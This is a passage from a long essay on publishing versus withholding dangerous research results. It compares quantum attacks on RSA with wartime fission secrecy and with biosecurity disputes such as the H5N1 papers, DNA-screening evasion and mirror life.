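If AI doubled the RAND rate to about 11.5% a year, the chance of rediscovery within nine years would rise from 41% to about 67%. A result that was worth withholding at the old rate might then be worth publishing, especially if publication would still speed up the defence.

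The change will be hard to measure. The first version of *Taking Stock* mistakenly counted automatic reports as independent discoveries, and AI agents can produce far more of these reports. A useful study would compare the same software before and after the agents became common, count repeated reports from one party only once, and separate discoveries by attackers from those by defenders. If software makers find and patch their own flaws sooner, a secret flaw will stop working sooner, but users will be safer.

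### Is there a stable middle way?

Google's secrecy failed because rivals could work backwards from what it had published. A laboratory that publishes nothing gives them no clues, so Ivezic argues that only full openness and full silence are stable, and that lawyers, export-control officials and security agencies will push laboratories towards silence.

He prefers openness, because defenders around the world use the published papers to plan. But he expects that within a few years the papers will no longer show how close anyone is to breaking encryption. He cites American export rules from 2024 as evidence of the pressure towards secrecy. Under those rules, a laboratory may need a licence even to share certain quantum knowledge with a foreign colleague in the same building. Google's decision to consult the US government before publishing is consistent with that pressure.

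His evidence that laboratories have already started withholding results is much weaker. Several unconnected people have told him that at least two companies are doing so, but he calls this "corridor talk" and says that he can't verify any of it and that his argument doesn't depend on it. His advice to migrate without waiting for more papers would also bring work to consulting firms like his, though governments give similar advice for their own reasons.

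Partial disclosure tends not to last, as Ivezic argues and the Infineon case also shows. When it fails, the full result usually becomes public, which is what Ivezic wants. Defenders still have the published estimate and gain the details they need to check it. The failure is serious only if attackers can use the method before defenders are ready.

Withholding a result completely is also a less reliable way to keep it secret than he suggests. Other researchers rediscovered and published both of the 1970s secrets he cites, and outsiders gradually found many of the flaws in the RAND collection even though their owners had disclosed nothing. Silence probably does delay rediscovery, but the next person to find the result may also keep quiet, so the first may not know that it is no longer secret. A laboratory could therefore keep withholding a method from defenders for years after an attacker had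 found it.

Withholding results can also alert rivals. Ivezic tells readers to treat a drop in the number of papers as a possible sign of progress, and a rival government can make the same inference. In a small field, someone will notice if the leading groups all stop publishing, as a Soviet physicist noticed with fission research in 1942.

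## What happened when physicists stopped publishing on fission?

In 1939 a small group of physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission because they feared Germany would use the results to build a bomb. The attempt failed within about two months. A second attempt in 1940 succeeded, and most American research on fission went unpublished until the war ended.

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus. Each split releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could generate electricity or power a bomb. At the start of 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released.

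### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, though nobody had observed one. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) writes that Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists rejected the proposal. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the reactions he then had in mind. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

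The discovery of fission gave Leo Szilard a process that might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In January 1939 he approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

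On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He said physicists in New York might agree to withhold their results, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

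Fermi's and Szilard's teams found the same thing in March and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi, who wanted to publish, and Fermi asked the journal to delay printing.

At the end of March, Szilard's group sent Paris a detailed plan. Authors would keep submitting papers to journals so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would not print them until they were sure publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did a group in Washington that had been working on neutrons. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted anyone could keep important results from military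 experts. The plan now mainly needed the agreement of the French.

### Why Joliot refused

Joliot's group believed a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were more interested in nuclear power, and they thought they might struggle to raise money for it if others published first. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle. The French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They might have found a request from Fermi or Bohr more plausible.

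An American news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had announced the French result first. That group had seen a different and harmless effect. The French cabled that the plan was "very reasonable" but came too late. Szilard explained the mistake, and Joliot replied that he would publish. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), instead attributes Joliot's decision to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart had the cables, so his account is probably more accurate.

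On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true average is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper alarmed physicists in several countries. Two groups in Germany wrote to the authorities, and official research began there. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and started experiments. Weart thinks the paper may have encouraged Soviet research as well.

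Weart says that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". That fairly describes what happened in Germany, but the paper also alerted Britain, whose research later persuaded the Americans that they could build a bomb in time for the war.

### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, because they had not yet established reputations. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they liked.

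Some physicists had already started withholding their work. Szilard held back his own paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping a measurement on graphite secret, but he did so after George Pegram of Columbia asked him to. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium.

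Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted but had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The mistake exposed a weakness of letting authors decide what to publish, since they can only withhold a dangerous result if they recognise the danger.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a central review. He had persuaded the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to appoint a committee on publications, and he chaired its subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He and his colleagues reviewed each paper by mail. They released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers,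 promising that these would be published later under their original dates. Within a few weeks they controlled everything published on fission in America, with no help from the government.

In a telephone interview (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled naming the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He said that its members had no official clearance and that he had left Szilard off because some people were prejudiced against him.

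Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed mainly because the war had changed people's minds. As the German army defeated France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed fewer people to agree, because nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*.

The government soon took over the censorship. Vannevar Bush became head of a new defence research committee in June 1940 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, blocked further articles on uranium. The Army took charge of the bomb project and its secrets in 1942. Wellerstein says the scientists who began the censorship expected it to be temporary, and that even the military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war. The journal eventually printed the withheld plutonium papers. APS News (2024) reports on a folder of 1940s letters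 in which three leading physicists debated when to release the research.

### An estimate that was far too low

In March 1940, while Americans were still publishing, two refugee physicists in Birmingham wrote the memorandum that Aaronson later compared to Google's withheld circuits. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so it largely determined how big an industrial effort a bomb would need. The memorandum was therefore an attack-cost estimate, although Frisch and Peierls would not put a price on the plant and said only that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

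Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams, while the modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Their estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80 because they had overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits. But they warned that the critical size was uncertain and that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, judges that their analysis was otherwise sound, and *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends their guess as reasonable for the time.

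Frisch and Peierls were unsure whether secrecy would work. All the theory needed for a bomb was in print, so Germany might already be developing one. But perhaps nobody there had realised that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb possible, and then even a rumour could start a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. They asked for the report to be kept secret, and Peierls typed it himself because they did not want to trust a secretary, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*.

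The memorandum reached a British government committee that was about to disband. The government revived the committee as the MAUD Committee, but at first did not tell Frisch and Peierls about its work because they were officially enemy aliens. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee raised the estimate to about ten kilograms in 1941. That was still much too low, but the experts had corrected much of the error without publishing anything.

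American officials had by then concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult for the current war. The British sent them the MAUD report, but the chairman of the US uranium committee did not pass it on. A British visitor eventually came to ask what had happened to it and persuaded Bush and others that the bomb was feasible. Wellerstein considers this the turning point and gives little weight to the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. By late 1942 Bush expected the project to cost $400 million and deliver bombs around the beginning of 1945. It cost $2 billion and produced its first bombs in July 1945.

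Nobody can know whether Britain and America would have gone ahead so soon if their estimate of the critical mass had been correct. But a secret estimate was enough to start the work, because a few officials could order it. The risk was that a single official could also delay it, as the American chairman did for months.

### Did secrecy mislead German physicists?

Fermi's graphite measurement is the most famous case in which withholding a result is said to have changed history. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got a less favourable result in January 1941 and judged graphite unsuitable. German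 researchers then relied on heavy water and never had enough of it.

Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Quist gives much the same account in *Security Classification of Information*. On this view, Bothe made an error that the American paper would have corrected.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, re-examined both countries' wartime reports and came to a different conclusion. Bothe's graphite contained boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons, and his colleague Wilhelm Hanle pointed this out within months. The German Army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it rejected graphite because it considered a purer kind practically impossible to make. Coke, the usual raw material for graphite, was also desperately short in Germany, and steelmakers needed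 it.

The Americans had similar trouble. Fermi and Bothe ran the same test for impurities within two weeks of each other, and both missed much of the boron. Park and colleagues also argue that Fermi's encouraging value of 1940 was partly due to errors in his method. American physicists were still seriously considering other moderators until they learned of an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. The government then gave their graphite the highest priority in war production.

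This account is more convincing because it is based on what German officials knew and wrote when they made the decision. The older story relies a good deal on what Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, said after the war. Still, a favourable American figure in 1940 might have led Germany to look harder for pure graphite before Bothe's experiment. *New report* (2015), on a study of Szilard's campaign by the AI research institute MIRI, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

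In the exposure-window model, *a* was probably small for this result, because the material was the main thing Germany lacked. Secrecy may also have misled people on the Allied side. Weart notes that French physicists who escaped to Britain favoured heavy water and that the British followed them, although the American measurement could have led them towards graphite.

### Flerov and the missing papers

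Readers of the journals could tell that something had changed. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had openly announced "voluntary censorship". The *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice because so little new research could be printed.

Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, was a Soviet lieutenant in 1942 when he got hold of some foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"), he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished and concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin, recommending that Soviet scientists resume their research and build one too. Ptak, on his bookshop's blog, quotes a similar recollection from Igor Golovin, a colleague of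 the later head of the Soviet project, who said that American silence about Flerov's own discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed.

Flerov was right, but his letter may not have made much difference. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that the Kremlin became interested because of Soviet spies' reports on British and American plans, sent soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Even Scientific Russia says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

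Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a project existed, but he could not learn from them how to carry it out. This did the Americans little harm if Stalin already had better information from spies. It could have done more harm if a rival had good physicists but no spies. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but these could not hide that well-known researchers had gone silent on a subject they had been racing to publish on.

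### Secrets worked out from open sources

After the war, Bush advised President Truman that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of its construction and manufacture. He thought America could not keep the underlying science from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act made a similar distinction, but its drafters found it hard to separate basic science from technical information. According to Quist, the final Act of 1946 restricted nearly all information about atomic energy. It treated such information as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen thought of it.

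In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how much protection this secrecy gave. It hired recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. The project was called the "Nth Country" exercise, after whichever country might next acquire the bomb. The physicists finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged their design credible. The government has released only a heavily censored version of the summary report.

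The exercise suggests that *r* for a basic design was high by the 1960s, at least for trained physicists with a laboratory's support. It is weaker evidence about 1940, because the Livermore team knew that a bomb was possible and could use twenty years of published physics, including the government's own Smyth Report. They also did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which is the hardest part for a real country.

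The government lost another secret in 1979. It sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance. A judge blocked publication for about six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar material by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article, so the appeals court never decided whether the rule on "born classified" information was constitutional.

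Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. Readers could tell from the court case that this article, unlike most public speculation about the hydrogen bomb, was worth taking seriously. Gidney had a similar worry about Google's circuits. But Morland and Hansen show only that determined outsiders could assemble the information by 1979, more than 25 years after the first hydrogen bomb. The secrecy may have been useful for part of that time.

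### How far the comparison with quantum computing holds

In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the crucial neutron experiments, and Szilard's plan still failed because one of them refused. Many more groups now work on quantum attacks, and they have no war to unite them. Physicists also usually post their papers online before any editor sees them, so controlling a journal, as Breit did with *Physical Review*, would no longer keep most results secret.

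The two cases are more alike in that both depend on scarce hardware. In the comments on his post about Google's result, Aaronson compared judging quantum computers by the largest number they have factored to asking physicists in 1943 for at least a small nuclear explosion. The physicists could not produce one until they had enough material, so it was better to ask how much they had made and how much they needed. For quantum computers, he recommends looking at error rates and the overhead of error correction. If he is right, defenders may not be warned by a gradual series of small attacks, which makes the published estimates more important to them.

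The biggest difference is how many people must act to mount a defence. Frisch and Peierls wrote that no effective shelters were available on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. A handful of officials could arrange that, so publishing the critical mass would have added almost nothing to *d*. Post-quantum migration depends on thousands of organisations that no government could warn in secret. The reasons for hiding the critical mass in 1940 therefore don't apply to the number of qubits needed to break RSA.

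They apply better to the circuits, which most defenders don't need. But Breit and his successors had to keep their secrets for only about five years, during a war and with the Army's help from 1942. A group that withheld a circuit in 2026 would have to keep it secret for about nine years without that help.

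## What do biologists publish, and what do they withhold?

When biologists have disagreed about whether to publish a result, they have usually published it in full, sometimes after a delay, and have withheld details in only a few cases. These disputes have arisen in peacetime, and no one has had authority over all the journals involved, which are spread across several countries. By contrast, a war and the dominance of a single journal helped Breit control what physicists published.

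### An attack on the milk supply

In 2005 Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his graduate student Yifan Liu estimated how much harm terrorists could do by putting botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply. Their paper, *Analyzing a bioterror attack on the food supply*, used a mathematical model rather than laboratory work. The model related the size of an attack to the number of victims, so the paper comes closer than most biology papers to an attack-cost estimate.

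The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), asked the journal not to. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, he called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and said it gave too much detail about weak points in milk production and distribution. A department spokesman added that HHS, not the Academy, would have to deal with it if the worst happened.

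The request surprised Wein, who had discussed the work the previous autumn with HHS, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. An HHS official had then asked for a copy, and when Wein heard nothing more he assumed nobody objected. He still thought the journal was right to wait and listen.

PNAS published the paper on 28 June without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal, defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). He argued that terrorists would learn nothing useful from the paper that they could not already find on the internet, while defenders had a good deal to gain. Many of the government's rules for protecting food were voluntary, and an alarmed public could help get every company to follow them.

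These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If everything in the paper was already on the internet, defenders could have found it there too. The paper was useful to them because Wein and Liu had collected scattered facts and calculated what followed from them, and an attacker could benefit from the same work. Alberts may have been right that the benefit to attackers was small, but the public availability of each fact doesn't show that.

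The dispute also differs from the one over RSA because the defenders were few enough to warn in private, and Wein had already warned them. The best reason for publishing was therefore to put pressure on people who knew about the danger and had done too little. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) quotes Wein as seeing "no perceptible move" in industry or government towards guarding food against deliberate attack. Wein and Liu had recommended simple precautions, such as better locks, which companies could adopt quickly once they decided to.

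The month's delay was useful because officials told the Academy during the talks that the industry had improved its processing since the attacks of September 2001, so the country might be safer than the model implied. Here the officials had better information than the outsiders, and a private conversation was enough to obtain it. In the dispute over DES, by contrast, officials had made a weak system look strong and outsiders had corrected them.

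PNAS had followed a 2003 statement in which many journals promised to review dual-use papers for security risks. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the dispute showed the statement was not enough and that editors needed real guidelines. The government's new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first met two days after publication, and Alberts suggested that it study the paper.

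Reviewers can also easily miss this kind of work. In a paper commissioned for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman point out that modelling studies usually come from outside the laboratories that biosafety committees inspect. The people who do these studies often know little about biosafety rules.

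### The H5N1 dispute

The board's hardest case came six years later and involved H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people.

In 2011, two research groups found evidence that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam each produced a modified virus that spread this way between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier his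 to the American journal *Science*.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes what followed. NIH did not realise how sensitive the results were until the groups submitted their manuscripts. The NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn and recommended in December that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This would warn governments that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus without showing would-be attackers how to make one. Google tried a similar separation with its circuits in 2026.

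HHS adopted the recommendation but could not enforce it. Both journals chose to wait. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, agreed to pause experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible. They had planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In February the WHO convened a small group of flu and public health experts in Geneva, who favoured publishing both papers in full. Two Americans at the meeting did not support that conclusion, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. They were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the research.

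The two groups then revised their papers to explain their results more clearly, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

| Question | The 12 members in favour | The 6 members against publishing Fouchier's results |
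|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the results soon? | No. The viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. | Yes. Fouchier's viruses seemed to be both. |
| Would the data help surveillance and vaccines? | Probably. They could help health agencies judge new strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. | Not soon. Viruses in nature may evolve differently, and looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. |
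| Would secrecy damage international cooperation? | Yes. Other countries might think that the US was hiding information they needed. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing would probably be limited in the near term. |

The members disagreed mainly about facts. Both sides read the same manuscript but came to different conclusions about how lethal the modified virus was. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) also notes that accounts of this varied. Outsiders could not settle the question because the board had relied partly on unpublished data about the virus's spread and on a classified briefing. One of the six complained in a letter to NIH that a flawed review had led to a flawed decision, and NIH disputed this in its reply.

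The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and said that such information would need a separate decision. *Nature* and *Science* published the full studies in May and June.

The WHO followed up with safety guidance for laboratories working on modified H5N1, which CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* summarises.

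Fouchier said that he and Kawaoka were shocked to learn that their groups had independently found some of the same mutations. Withholding one group's results would not have kept those mutations secret for long if the other group had published. But both were leading laboratories with government funding, so this is weak evidence about whether terrorists could have rediscovered the mutations.

### Why nobody could share the redacted parts

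Redaction made sense only if health agencies and flu researchers could still get the missing details. HHS promised to set up a secure way to share them, in a statement the National Academies later reprinted. Both journals had agreed in principle to print redacted papers if the government set up such a system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, but the government never managed to do so.

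Part of the difficulty was deciding who should have access. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later told the National Academies that sharing on a need-to-know basis was infeasible. Someone would have to hold the data, set the criteria and judge each request, and he did not see how information sent to a university or a public health laboratory could stay confidential. He also worried that other scientists could not check or build on a redacted paper.

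Researchers who agreed to restrict their results could also lose an exemption from American export controls. The exemption covers fundamental research, but only if researchers ordinarily publish it and the government does not require a security review first. Without the exemption, they might need a licence to share the details with foreign colleagues.

Flu research also depends on virus samples from many countries. Under a WHO agreement, countries that provide samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service warned that some might see redaction as a breach of that agreement and stop sending samples, which would weaken the surveillance the research was meant to improve. The experts in Geneva concluded redaction was "not viable" for the two papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

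The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He thought basic research was exempt but applied under protest. On 23 April, HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported that the journal was still waiting for the government's decision. The government granted the licence a few days later. In 2013 a court ruled that he had needed the licence. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, which left open whether the law had required one.

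All 18 voting members of the NSABB still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results in future cases. *Nature*, however, decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or limit them to selected readers. Campbell said that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment of their risks and the journal had rejected none of them on those grounds.

### From reviewing papers to refusing funds

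By the time a journal receives a dangerous result, several people already have it. The NSABB therefore wanted officials to identify risky projects early, and just before its March 2012 meeting the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to look for them. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. NIH checked 785 projects that used them and found ten that raised serious concern, seven of which involved flu.

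The government has more power over experiments than over papers. A presidential directive from the 1980s says that officials may not restrict the reporting of federally funded research unless it is classified or a law allows them to. But they can refuse to fund the research.

Successive administrations have tried to decide which experiments to refuse. The government paused funding for some experiments in 2014, set up a review panel in 2017 and announced a broader policy in 2024. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that critics say these measures failed to restrict the most dangerous work. It adds that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

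President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, and they missed that deadline. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff viewed the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced "and then quickly rescinded".

The White House approved the replacement more than a year later, on 20 July 2026, and released it on 28 July. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the HHS office for health emergencies, the policy bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain international research. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Everyone involved in a project must attest that it falls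 outside the prohibited categories before work can begin, and an independent body will review research that may be dangerous.

Under earlier policies, officials relied mainly on lists of pathogens. They must now consider what the research could lead to, as Cobb (2026) explains for a federation of American biological societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Officials should be less likely to miss a risky experiment on an unlisted organism, but researchers may find it harder to predict which projects will qualify. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* adds that privately funded scientists may also face new oversight and reporting rules.

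ASPR says that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work, although its aims include "safeguarding knowledge" from high-risk experiments. It will probably affect publication mainly by preventing some experiments from being done. This avoids the problem of sharing redacted details, but defenders also lose whatever they would have learned from those experiments. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology has raised the same concern.

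### Hazards without a quick fix

A new flu vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute around the world, and a virus that spreads easily could reach most countries in that time. As with RSA, a 90-day delay before publication would give defenders almost no protection. This is why Imperiale and Relman think decisions about dangerous research should depend partly on whether countermeasures exist and people have the means to use them.

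The exposure-window model needs a small change for contagious diseases, because a single release during the window could start a pandemic. Publication may also increase the number of people who could cause one, and so raise the risk in every year.

Suppose that a good vaccine is ten years away and that the chance of a deliberate release is 1% a year. The chance of at least one release before the vaccine arrives is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Suppose also that publishing a method doubles the yearly risk to 2% but speeds up the vaccine. If the vaccine arrives in five years, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, which is again about 9.6%. If it arrives in eight years, the total risk is about 15%. These numbers are invented, but when publication doubles a small yearly risk, it has to cut the time to a vaccine roughly in half to keep the total risk from rising.

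The usual reply is that secrecy can also delay the vaccine. Researchers who test vaccines and drugs need to know what the virus can do, and surveillance laboratories need to know which changes are worrying. Most members of the NSABB accepted this argument in 2012. If secrecy delayed the vaccine by another ten years, the risk in the example would reach 18% even without publication.

The strength of this reply depends on what defenders need to know. A government can decide to stockpile vaccines once it knows that H5N1 could become airborne. Only specialists who examine virus samples can use a list of mutations, and the minority on the board doubted that existing surveillance could catch a dangerous strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself suggested looking for the traits that mutations produce, because different mutations can have the same effect. The case for publishing the general finding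 was therefore much stronger than the case for publishing every detail, but the details had legitimate users, and nobody had found a way to share the details with those users privately.

Imperiale has suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Researchers tried this in 2013 with a supposedly new botulinum toxin, type H, which scientists at the California Department of Public Health had found in a sample from a baby with botulism. The researchers would release the sequence only once there was an antitoxin, a sensible condition because it tied release to a defence rather than to a date. But an existing antitoxin worked, so the defence had been available from the start.

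A better test would have shortened the delay without exposing anyone. Researchers who withhold a result because no countermeasure exists should quickly give independent laboratories what they need to check that claim. This carries little risk because a few laboratories that already work with the toxin can do the tests.

### Fixing the screening software first

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used both coordinated disclosure and tiered access, in which people pass more vetting to see more sensitive details. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They designed the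 proteins on computers but did not make any, so they could not say how many would have worked.

The team told the developers of the screening software before telling the public. Together they wrote and distributed a patch. The patched software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The team then published the weakness, the general approach and the results in *Science*, but withheld the sequences and some of the computer code.

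The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use and share the material. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it could be, and asks for more justification before releasing the more sensitive parts. The arrangement allows material to be made public if the danger passes, and the archive to be handed to another organisation if IBBIS can no longer run it.

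This arrangement answers most of the questions that Campbell thought made restricted sharing impractical. One organisation holds the data, and it has criteria and people to apply them. The arrangement cannot fully answer his last question, because a signed agreement will not stop a careless or dishonest user from leaking a file. It is also easier to run than one for flu would have been, because fairly few specialists develop screening software, while surveillance laboratories worldwide might have asked for the H5N1 data.

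Even after the patch, about 3% of the most likely sequences still passed screening, and some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all. Publication also revealed to attackers that redesigning a protein might help them avoid detection, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. But most of the harm from publishing would have come before the patch, and the companies that needed a warning already had one.

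### Mirror life

Some scientists have published a warning because they believed publicity could prevent the danger. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that such a bacterium might escape the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check, as well as the immune defences of people, animals and plants. If it spread in the environment, people might have no way to remove it.

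The 38 scientists who signed the article, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, published it in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take major investment, which left time to prevent it. They recommended that scientists not try to create one, and that funders not support such work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs.

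The defence against this organism is not to build it, so the scientists and funders who might otherwise work towards it need to know the risk. That is a reason to publish, although a hazard with no cure would normally be a reason for silence. A private warning could have reached the leading laboratories, but new ones could have started the same work later without hearing it. In the exposure-window model, an early warning has a large *d* because it could prevent the dangerous research from starting.

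The warning could also attract someone who wants to cause harm. That person would face the same scientific obstacles as everyone else, so *a* was probably small in 2024, but it would grow if researchers published ways around those obstacles. The article is therefore a good precedent for announcing a danger early, but not for publishing the steps that would bring it closer.

### Data used to train AI models

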